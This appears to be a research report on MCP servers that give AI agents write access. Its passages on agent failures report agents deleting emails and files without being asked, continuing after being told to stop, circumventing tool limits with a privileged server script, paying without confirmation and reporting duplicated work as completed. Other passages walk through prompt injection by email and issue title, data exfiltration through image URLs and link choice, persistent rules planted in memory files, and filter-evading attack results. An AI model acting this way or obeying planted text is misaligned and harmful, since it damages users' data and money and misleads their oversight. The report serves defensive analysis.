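The same check showed that a quick scan of names and descriptions can miss most destructive tools. Yao and colleagues had first used a program that looked for signs such as verbs like "delete" and "send" in the name, a warning in the description or a declared label. It flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools. It never found 131 of them in the code, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways, and it found the other 134 but detected none of these signs. Servers' own safety labels cannot fill the gap, because 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had none.

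Payments are one kind of destructive action. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the servers in the data. Human reviewers agreed with the model's payment labels 83% of the time.

Stein's sample covers only part of what developers have published. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools, about seven and a half times as many as Stein had, from the code of 110,482 servers listed in 17 directories, several of them Chinese. They classified only 15% of the tools they could sort as software development, while Stein put 67% under software and IT. Much of the gap may come from the categories, since Tang and colleagues count infrastructure and data separately. If the mix of work really is different, the share of write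 tools could differ too, but Tang and colleagues did not sort tools by whether they write.

Many published servers also do not work. When Afsar tried to start the 400 randomly drawn servers, only 195 completed the opening exchange with the client. Another 150 failed for reasons other than credentials, 53 needed credentials that Afsar did not supply, and the packages for two were unavailable. Percentages based on all published servers therefore count many that no agent could use as they stand. Counting only the servers that start could understate write access, if servers that can write are more likely to need credentials.

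### Which "most" holds

Rosenblat and colleagues' statement is probably true of servers, though Stein's evidence supports it and their own does not. It is false of tools, because roughly two-thirds of the tools in Stein's data do not write.

The evidence is stronger for the servers that people install. Every action tool is on a server that can write, so servers that can write account for at least the 65% of tool downloads that go to action tools, and for more once their read-only tools are included. In the invented example above, servers that can write received 290 of the 330 installs, or 88%. Stein does not report the real figure, and the 65% minimum depends on the same few popular servers as before.

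These measures describe which tools agents have, not how agents use them. An agent with a browser server may read pages all day and never submit a form. But for someone deciding whether to connect a server, the share of servers that can write is more informative than the share of tools that can, because a hijacked agent needs only one suitable write tool to do damage.

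## Why servers come with write access

Counts of servers and tools don't show why developers published them. Some reasons are documented, because a few companies have described their decisions and services publish the permissions they grant. Others are inferred from how the servers work.

### Users want the task finished

An agent needs write access to move a meeting, close a bug report or answer an email. In the plumber example, a read-only agent could find the invoice and draft a reply, but the user would have to copy the reply into an email and send it.

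The best-documented case of this pressure comes from Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. Roe-Meschke and Johnson report in *WriteGuard* that the number of MCP servers the company built for its own staff grew from 13 in April 2026 to 27. All of the servers began read-only, so employees' agents could search the issue tracker, the code host, the wiki and operational systems but could not change them. As models improved and teams gained experience, people in engineering, product, design, sales and customer success began asking for tools that could make changes. Cloudflare built a layer of controls and then expanded write access.

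Roe-Meschke and Johnson are announcing a product that controls write tools, so they have a reason to present demand as strong, and they don't say how many requests there were. But they know the order of events first-hand, and the requests from sales and customer success suggest that programmers are not the only people who want agents to act.

For public servers, the evidence of demand is less direct. Rosenblat and colleagues, in the article that O'Reilly reprinted, infer that developers want agents to act because many servers can both read and write. The number of such servers doesn't prove this, since a developer may include write tools only because they were easy to add. The growing download share of action tools is better evidence, although those downloads include people who installed a server for its read tools.

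### Servers copy the services they wrap

Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server as a proxy between an AI application and an external service. The service usually already has an API, which is a set of operations that other programs can call. These include operations to create, update and delete things, because ordinary apps need them. The easiest way to build a server is to turn each operation into a tool.

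A Gmail server by Shinzo Labs, listed on MagicSlides, appears to follow this pattern. The listing groups its tools under "Supported Endpoints", and "endpoints" is the usual term for an API's individual operations. The tools include `send_message`, `delete_message` (which deletes permanently), `batch_delete_messages`, and `stop_mail_watch`, which turns off push notifications about mailbox changes. Few people would ask an assistant to do that last task, so the developer probably worked through the API rather than a list of things users want.

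Developers who copy an API into a server still choose which of its operations to include. Gmail's API can send email, but the nine tools in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, as of August 2026, only search, read, label and draft. Other developers plausibly include write tools because the APIs they copy have write operations, but this is an inference.

### One credential serves every tool

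A server typically holds one token for each user and uses it for all its tools, so the token must permit everything those tools do. Google divides access to Gmail into scopes, and an app asks the user to grant specific ones. The table shows which of the five invented mail tools would work under each of the main scopes.

| Scope | What it permits | Mail tools that work |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | `search_messages`, `read_message` |
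| `gmail.send` | Sending email | `send_message` |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending email | `create_draft`, `send_message` |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing, sending and organising, but not deletion that bypasses the trash | All five |
| Full mail access | All of the above and immediate, permanent deletion | All five |

An agent limited to `gmail.readonly` can't even mark an email as read, because Gmail stores the unread mark as a label, and changing a message's labels requires `gmail.modify`.

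Gmail has no scope that permits drafting but not sending. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the drafting tool needs `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or full access, and all three also permit sending. A server that only saves drafts therefore holds a token that could send email.

Let *T* be the operations that a server's tools offer and *C* the operations that its token permits. Through that server, an agent can do only what is in both:

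*T* ∩ *C*

The program itself can do everything in *C*. The difference matters if the developer is malicious, if an attacker steals the token, or if the developer later adds a tool.

The access that Google's setup guide requests for its own server doesn't match what the server's tools need. The guide tells developers to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, so the token permits sending although no tool sends. The guide also lists `label_message`, which needs `gmail.modify` or full access according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. If a developer follows the guide exactly, Gmail should reject the labelling calls. Adding `gmail.modify` would fix that, but the token would then also permit moving any message to the trash.

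Other products request the broad scope from the start. Amazon's assistant Quick requests both `gmail.modify` and `gmail.send` when a user connects Gmail, according to AWS's *Gmail integration*, although `gmail.modify` already includes sending. The software vendor Veryfront requests `gmail.modify` for reading, drafting, sending, labelling and trashing. With either product, a user who only wants to search old mail also grants permission to send.

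Google's review rules may be another reason servers come with write access. Google puts `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify` in its strictest category, "restricted", and `gmail.send` in a milder one. The categories depend on how much user data an app can reach, not on what it can change. A developer whose app needs to read email therefore faces the strictest review even without write access. Any influence of this on developers is an inference. Google does advise them to choose the narrowest scope they can, and adds that users are more willing to grant limited scopes.

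### How Claude's Gmail connection gained sending

Claude's connection to Gmail moved from reading to writing in stages. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* listed creating and modifying emails as things the connection could not do. Later, Claude could save a draft reply in Gmail, according to O'Callaghan's *Claude Gmail integration*, on the website of the email software company Fyxer. In August 2026, Claude gained the ability to send, reply to and forward emails. Anthropic's *Gmail* now lists 24 tools, only six of which are read-only. The others include `send_message`, `forward`, `trash_message` and `create_filter`.

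Google has no draft-only scope, so when Claude could only draft emails, the token it used must already have permitted sending. Claude couldn't send them because it had no send tool, and Anthropic could add one without a broader permission from Google.

Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, by contrast, went "beyond search" on 7 July 2026, when Claude gained tools to send email, change calendars and edit files, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Administrators had to consent to a larger set of permissions and switch the tools on before members of their organisation could use them.

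Accounts differ on whether Claude asks before sending an email, partly because the default changed. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* quotes Anthropic's statement that asking was the default, so the headline described an option that users could turn on. In late October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that Claude asks for approval by default before each email, with no exception for individual users.

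The current version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* limits that promise to sessions "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send, reply and forward without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. According to an update of 22 October in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

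A Pro subscriber who opens a new session and has never changed a setting may therefore find that Claude sends email without asking, so the August headline describes the default more accurately now than it did then. To be asked each time, the subscriber can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool's permission to "Always ask".

Anthropic also has a documentation page that still lists the Gmail connection as read-only. The page is probably out of date, since the support page and the tool listing both include sending email.

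### Browsers stand in for missing APIs

Some services have no API, or restrict who can use it. Rosenblat and colleagues, in the article that O'Reilly reprinted, argue that a browser is then often the simplest way for an agent to reach the service, and sometimes the only one. Browsing is inefficient, because the agent may work through several pages of menus and boilerplate to find something that one API request would return, and websites may block automated visitors. Rosenblat and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people use browser servers to get around restrictive APIs. This too is an inference, because star counts don't record why anyone chose a server.

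A browser can reach the same data as a dedicated tool. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can get to a user's Google Drive files through a Drive tool, through a browser with the user's Google login, or by running code with an API token. The Drive tool and the API token come with scopes, so the user can grant less than full access. With a browser logged in to the user's account, ChatGPT can do whatever the user can do on the site, including sharing or deleting files.

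A developer can't easily make a browser server read-only by leaving out the tools that write, because the agent also needs the clicking tool to read. Write access in browser servers is therefore mostly a by-product of how websites work.

### Why search, database and finance servers often only read

The article that O'Reilly reprinted suggests that read-only access is common for the two exceptions in the Rosenblat data "likely because data integrity is critical to ensuring reliability". The researchers did not test this guess.

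This explanation fits databases best. An agent answering a question about last month's sales has no need to change the sales table, and a wrong change could spread to every report and program that uses it. The explanation fits search less well, because a search engine gives its users nothing to change. The same may be true of many finance servers, if they supply share prices or company accounts from a provider whose customers can only look things up. If so, these servers also copy the services they wrap, and are read-only because those services are. This is also an inference, which one could test by checking how many read-only finance servers connect to an API that offers trades or payments.

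Developers have built write tools for financial services that let customers make transactions. Stein mentions a server from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that can send cryptocurrency, and one for the trading program MetaTrader that can execute trades. Caution may still limit write access in products for the general public. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets US subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. The announcement covers viewing balances and spending and asking questions about them, with no mention of moving money.

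### What a read-only agent leaves undone

Read-only access adds little work for the user when the task is a single email, perhaps a minute of copying and pasting, but the work grows with the number of changes. An agent that isn't allowed to label messages can list 300 emails that belong in a folder, but the user then has to move each one, which takes about as long as sorting them without help.

Agents can't do some work at all unless they can save files. According to Anthropic, a team at the software company Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, another customer, agents run experiments overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, but they don't depend on anything unusual about Claude.

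Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use Auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Agents can write with or without Auto mode, so the figure concerns the time people spend approving actions, not the value of write access. Teams that adopt Auto mode may also have already been more productive. Still, if approving each change slows people down, making each change by hand would slow them down more.

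Letting an agent draft email provides much of the benefit of letting it send email. With Google's own server, the agent saves a draft reply in Gmail, and the user reads and sends it. Most software has no such intermediate step for other tasks. A ticket is either open or closed, and saving a calendar event with guests sends the invitations.

Refusing narrow write tools can also push people towards broader ones. Rosenblat and colleagues, in the article that O'Reilly reprinted, argue for wider access to APIs because developers otherwise turn to fragile browser automation, where nobody has properly dealt with privacy and authorization. Their argument is about open APIs in general, but it also applies to a single mailbox. A server with a `send_message` tool and a `gmail.send` token can only send email. A user who can't get such a tool may let the agent use a browser that is logged in to Gmail,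 where it can also read, forward and delete everything in the account.

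## How write access widens the harm an attacker can do

An attacker can hijack a mail agent by emailing its user, as in the impostor's invoice example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

The attack does damage only if the agent reads the planted text, the model acts on it and the resulting call goes through:

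P(harm) = P(read) × P(attempt | read) × P(success | attempt)

P(read) depends on where the agent gets its text. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to read planted instructions if it visits the open web or uses other general-purpose tools.

P(attempt | read), the probability that an agent attempts the attack after reading the planted text, depends mostly on whether the model mistakes that text for an instruction from its user. Some models make this mistake far more often than others.

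P(success | attempt) depends on the agent's tools and on what the server's token permits. If the agent has no tool for an action, this probability is zero, even if the text completely fooled the model. For example, an agent with only `search_messages` and `read_message` can't empty a mailbox.

### What a read-only agent can still do for an attacker

Security engineers usually divide harm to data into three kinds. Data loses confidentiality when the wrong people see it, integrity when someone changes it or acts on it without permission, and availability when its owner can't access it. The table compares what an attacker could do with a hijacked mail agent, depending on which tools the agent has.

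| Tools | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_messages` and `read_message` | Mail leaks only if the way the host displays the answer leaks it | The mailbox stays the same, but the answer may be false | The mailbox stays intact |
| The same two and a web fetch | The attacker can receive anything the agent reads | The mailbox stays the same, but the answer may be false | The mailbox stays intact |
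| All five mail tools | The attacker can receive anything the agent reads | The attacker can email anyone in the user's name | The attacker can move messages to the trash |

An agent with read-only access can't delete data, send messages, or make payments from a connected bank account. But an attacker can still do permanent harm, because a leaked password, like a sent email, can't be taken back.

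A false answer can also cost the user money. Suppose the impostor's invoice contains text that leads the agent to report the impostor's bank account as the plumber's usual one. The agent changes nothing, but the user reads the summary and pays the impostor. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), design advice for agent developers, counts misinformation in the agent's reply among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. That is reasonable only if the user checks the answer before acting on it.

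Leaks are harder to rule out, because a web fetch can carry data out in the address it requests. To prevent this, Anthropic had restricted Claude's fetch tool to addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. As Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Ayush Paul found in 2026 that allowing those links was enough for a leak. Paul built a site on which the agent's choice of links revealed information about the user, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from opening such links.

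An agent may leak data even without a fetch tool. In September 2025, according to Willison, Noma Security showed that text from a public enquiry form could make Salesforce's agent add an image to its answer, with customers' email addresses in the image's URL. When a Salesforce user viewed the answer, the request for the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

### The lethal trifecta

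*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination behind these thefts. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, sees content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft can't happen.

Any tool can contribute one or two of these capabilities, and a session has every capability that at least one of its tools has.

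| Tool | Private data | Content from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_messages` | Yes | Yes, in subject lines | No |
| `read_message` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `create_draft` | No | No | No |
| `send_message` | No | No | Yes |
| `trash_message` | No | No | No |
| Web fetch | No | Yes | Yes |

No single tool in the table has all three, but `read_message` combined with either `send_message` or the web fetch tool does. A user who switches off `send_message` is little safer if another server still offers a fetch tool.

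Researchers have demonstrated the attack by planting text in the description of a calendar event, using a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine, according to Model Context Protocol. The protocol's maintainers consider the code tool the crucial part. They say a single planted instruction could make any agent with an unrestricted shell leak data, whether or not the shell comes from an MCP server. In their view, MCP adds an easy way for users to combine tools from several servers.

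A single server can also have all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that expose what it had read. The write tool that exposes the data in this case looks fairly harmless, since a pull request only proposes a change and deletes nothing.

### Harm without a leak

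The trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) calls this the trifecta's one problem, because planted text can cause other, nastier harms through an agent's tools. For example, an attacker who wants to delete a company's records doesn't need a way to send them out.

Meta therefore widened the third capability to "change state or communicate externally". Under its rule, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of the three capabilities in any session. A mail agent that reads strangers' email and the user's private messages may then send an email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

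Willison welcomed the rule but later objected to part of it in an update to his post *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrusted content and can change state but has no private data. Willison points out that such an agent can still do harm. For example, a planted instruction could make an agent that maintains a public wiki vandalise the pages.

### An experiment with a planted deletion

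Yao and colleagues tested how easily a read can lead to an unwanted write. They built a small MCP server for notes, with a read-only tool that lists titles and a tool that deletes a note. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete an old draft. The listing tool returned the titles, followed by a planted instruction to delete another note, which held tax records. Neither tool could send anything to a stranger, so the session lacked the trifecta.

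Three versions of the planted instruction posed as a note from the account's owner, a routine housekeeping rule and an error message, and a fourth used a standard wording from AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark. Each version ran five times on each of four software kits for building agents, which by default don't ask a person before a call. These runs were repeated for three set-ups of the server and planted text, described below, so each model had 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 runs.

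| Model | Runs that deleted the second note | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 215 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 | 64% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0% |

Four of the five models together deleted the note in 479 of their 960 runs, and DeepSeek's model never did. The choice of software kit mattered much less than the choice of model. Each kit hosted 240 of the 960 runs, and the models deleted the note in 105 to 126 of those.

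In one set-up, the server's only safeguard was a label marking the deletion tool as destructive. Models attempted the planted deletion 180 times, and all succeeded. P(success | attempt) in the formula above was therefore 1, so whether the deletion happened depended entirely on whether the model attempted it.

In the other two set-ups, the tool refused to delete anything unless the call contained a confirmation flag. The model could set this flag itself, and the tool's definition and refusal message both named it. Of the attempts where the planted text didn't mention the flag, 127 of 169 still succeeded, compared with 172 of 175 where it did.

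The experiment probably overstates how often a leading model would obey. All five models were low-cost, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. The user had also just asked for a deletion, so a request to delete one more note fitted the task. An instruction to pay a stranger would stand out more. The 180 successes are more broadly relevant, because nothing in the set-up would have stopped a better model that made the same mistake.

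### How often current models follow planted instructions

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark for leading models. It built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked well across models. Each attack is meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking or destroying data, compromising a system or moving money.

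Single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen (4.1%). The rate was 0.3% in coding tasks and 0.0% in tool-use tasks, which are closest to the mail agent.

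Anthropic published these figures about its own product, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker than its rivals.

The results also depend heavily on which attacks are tested. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The September report added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%.

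Attackers who can adapt succeed much more often than those who use a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The strongest version succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and in 12.8% when filters checked tool results for planted instructions. With the filters, at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up or get so many attempts.

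When a filter for cybersecurity risks flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes were against Opus 4.8. Someone who chooses a robust model may therefore still rely on a weaker one for part of the work.

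Defences that look strong against known attacks have failed in the same way. Willison summarises a 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

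Older and cheaper models, which many agents still run on, do worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that planted instructions compromised 19.6% of runs on average. But newer or larger models were not consistently safer in the benchmark. The attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 8.4% with both the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, down from 75.0% normally. An attacker who can't make an agent act may therefore still keep it from doing its job, even if the agent can only read.

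Even low success rates matter because attacks are easy to repeat. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, an email that reaches 100,000 agents hijacks about 100 of them. Willison argues that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. He is cautious about a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code in Auto mode. He would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that Auto mode could catch a malicious software package that the agent installs during ordinary work.

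### Two documented cases

In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its user without approval. Even though only the user received these emails, opening one could send data to an attacker, because the emails could contain images from outside websites. The data could include links that let anyone who has them download the user's files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. Willison described how a theft could happen and did not report an actual one.

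The other case involved Cline, a coding agent whose developers used an AI agent to sort the issues that the public filed on its GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack chain that began with text planted in an issue title and led to compromised production releases, the versions that Cline's users install. An agent that sorts issues needs only to read them and perhaps add a label, so this one must have had a way to reach much more. The harm could also spread to people who had never used the sorting agent.

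### Writes that come back as instructions

If an agent can only read, a hijacking usually ends with the session, because the next session starts with a fresh context. Write access can make the attack last. Many hosts begin each session by loading stored text, such as a settings file with the user's standing instructions or a memory file of the agent's notes about the user. If planted text leads the agent to add a rule to such a file, the host will load that rule in later sessions.

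The rule also has more authority once it is in the settings file, where it appears among the user's own instructions. A careful model might have ignored it in the email as a stranger's text. Deleting the email doesn't remove the rule from the settings file, so the attacker needs to succeed only once, and later sessions may involve tools or data that the first one didn't.

Other stored settings can have lasting effects without involving the model again. If an agent can create mail filters, an attacker could make it add one that hides a bank's messages, and the filter would keep hiding them until someone noticed.

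*Bad Memory* (2026) tested rules planted in an agent's memory and settings files for purposes such as leaking credentials, using a tool without permission and favouring a brand. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the brand rule as an attack and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the rule remained for later sessions. GPT-5.2 never made the unauthorised tool call, but it didn't recognise the planted text as malicious and moved it to another file.

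## Mistaken, unrequested and irreversible writes

An agent can do lasting damage without an attacker. It may misjudge what a call will do, change something nobody asked it to change, or repeat a call that had already worked.

### Accidental deletions

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her main Gmail account after it had worked correctly on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop, according to a second-hand account in 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

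Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it, because the model still has to act on the message. A host can guarantee a stop only by refusing to forward any more calls.

In another case, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software by working on copies and leaving the original files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one involved clearing out an old test folder with 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. Claude Code followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could list thousands of filenames but not restore the files. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

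The same deletion would have been harmless if the test folder had held only ordinary folders. In the earlier notation, Claude Code's mistake was about *s*, the state of the disk, which it had not checked properly. Yue's test account was falsely reassuring for a similar reason, since a tool that behaves well in one state may not in another.

The damage from such an accident often depends on whether there are backups. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The article also mentions that in April a Claude agent ran into an obstacle and deleted a company's entire database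 in nine seconds.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The list also can't show how often these accidents happen, because it leaves out the runs that went well.

### How often agents write unasked

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. One kind of agent used MCP server tools, and another called each platform's API directly from a terminal. The study ran both kinds with the same four models.

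The benchmark's automatic checks only confirmed that the requested change existed at the end, so an agent that also altered something else would still pass. Bechard and colleagues therefore separately examined every request that could change state.

Some tasks asked only for information, so any write was unrequested. The terminal agent made such writes in 9 of 465 runs (1.9%), and the tool-using agent in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In one task, the user asked the agent to read an RSS feed token, which works like a password for a news feed. Three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one, which can cut off any program still using the old one.

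The difference between the two agents rests on only 11 runs, so it is weak evidence that MCP tools make agents more careful. Bechard and colleagues do not describe the tool-using agent as cautious either. In 12 tasks on ServiceNow, an IT support platform, it got around its limited tools by creating a script that ran on the server with all the privileges of its credential.

Unrequested duplicates were also rare. In 200 runs that called for one new record, the terminal agent created a duplicate in two, and one of those two still counted as a success. Bechard and colleagues examined the requests, not the platforms' final state, and most of the tasks were short. They expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks, where one wrong record can trigger changes to others.

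An agent can also make a requested change too broadly. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone scenarios in which the user left some requirements unstated. In one scenario, the user needed to read small text on a PDF map. The Magnifier would have helped with that one document, but agents inverted the colours across the whole phone or enlarged the system text, which didn't affect the PDF.

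Agents changed a global setting instead of using a narrower tool in 43% of the scenarios where both were possible, and four models showed this pattern. When the request implied a temporary need, such as reducing motion during a video-editing session, 64% of runs included no plan to change the setting back. In an example about archiving old documents, 68% of agents never checked the review status, so they archived files awaiting legal review along with obsolete ones.

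These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and drew the percentages from runs that had partly failed. The agents also could not ask the user questions. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often they make them.

### Effect safety

Kovalenko and Redchych test whether agents follow two rules attached to their tool labels: read before a write, and get confirmation before a destructive call. They call a run effect-safe if the agent follows both rules and never repeats a non-idempotent write. Software can check all three conditions by replaying the calls, without a person or another model to judge them.

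The starting point was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Although instructed to confirm before any irreversible action, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. In 10% of tasks, it changed something unrelated to the request.

Training on correct examples removed these violations on the office tools. In the simulated shop, whose tools were new to the models, success on the 547 tasks rose from 74% to 79–83%, but unconfirmed destructive calls also rose, from 7 to 24–37. Every trained version paid without asking in at least 13 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. When the simulated user objected to the wording of the answer, the agent sometimes paid again.

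The models had apparently learned to confirm before using particular tools, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Three other small models showed the same pattern. Kovalenko and Redchych tried stating each tool's effect in its description and varying the tool names during training, but unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The experiments did not include larger models, which may generalise better.

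An effect-safe run can still do the wrong thing. In a harder set of office tasks, a trained model deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases where two events had the same title, and invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 cases where two people had the same name. It broke the three rules only about twice across all 775 tasks, because the simulated user approved whatever the agent proposed. A real user who approves without reading closely would give no more protection.

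### Why a failed read is easier to retry

If `search_messages` times out, the agent can simply call it again, since a read changes nothing.

Suppose a user with €1,000 in an account asks the agent to pay a plumber's €300 invoice. The agent calls a payment tool and the connection drops. The request may have been lost, leaving €1,000 in the account, or the payment may have gone through and only the acknowledgement was lost, leaving €700. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases.

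| What the agent does next | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again | €400: the plumber is paid twice | €700: correct |
| Assumes the payment worked | €700: correct | €1,000: the invoice is unpaid |
| Gives up and issues a refund | €1,000: the payment is offset | €1,300: a refund for a payment nobody made |
| Gives up and does nothing | €700: the payment remains | €1,000: nothing happened |

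Every choice is wrong in one of the two cases, so the agent has to find out which case it is in or use a tool that makes it safe to repeat the request. It can often find out by looking up the payment's status. A payment tool could also recognise the second request as a repeat and return the original result.

### Eight ways successful calls can add up to a bad result

These errors belong to a wider catalogue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). The paper lists eight ways a task made up of several calls can leave the outside world inconsistent with the decisions made during the task, even if each call works correctly.

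| Anomaly | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | Unknown outcome | The agent pays an invoice twice |
| Missing effect | Unknown outcome | An order goes ahead although the payment never happened |
| Orphaned compensation | Unknown outcome | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the payment went through |
| Residue | Order of steps | A non-refundable ticket remains after the agent abandons the trip |
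| Premature effect | Order of steps | A job offer goes out before approval, which the employer then refuses |
| Contaminated speculation | Order of steps | Invitations name a room that the agent has since released |
| Conflicting effects | Other parties | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | Other parties | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws |

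Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue excludes planning errors, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools that do something other than what they declare. It would therefore not cover Baude's lost lecture notes.

In their trip example, two correct bookings produce a bad result. The user has a budget of €1,500, and the agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Each price is within the budget, so a check on either booking alone would pass, but together they cost €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900.

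Booking one at a time doesn't necessarily help. If the agent buys the €900 flight first, it has €600 left, which is too little for the €700 hotel. If it books the refundable hotel first, it has €800 left, finds that the flight costs too much and cancels the hotel at no cost. The safest approach is to read both prices before booking anything, since the agent can then see that the total of €1,600 exceeds its €1,500 budget.

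Prices can still change between the check and the purchase. Some services can hold a price or a room for a limited time. But the flight and hotel may come from different companies, and one booking can fail after the other has succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software on the agent's side can't rule this out unless the companies' tools support a shared two-step process, in which each company first promises to complete its part and then makes it final.

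### How often agents repeat a write

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran agents on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work, and injected network faults. Li instructed the agents to carry out every action exactly once.

When the acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models checked whether the write had happened before trying again, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

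Checking did not reliably prevent duplicate writes when the first request was merely slow. The agent looked for the effect, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. The six strongest models duplicated the write in 56% of these cases. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. The agent then saw an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

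The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. A user who relies on that report may not discover the second payment until it appears on a bank statement.

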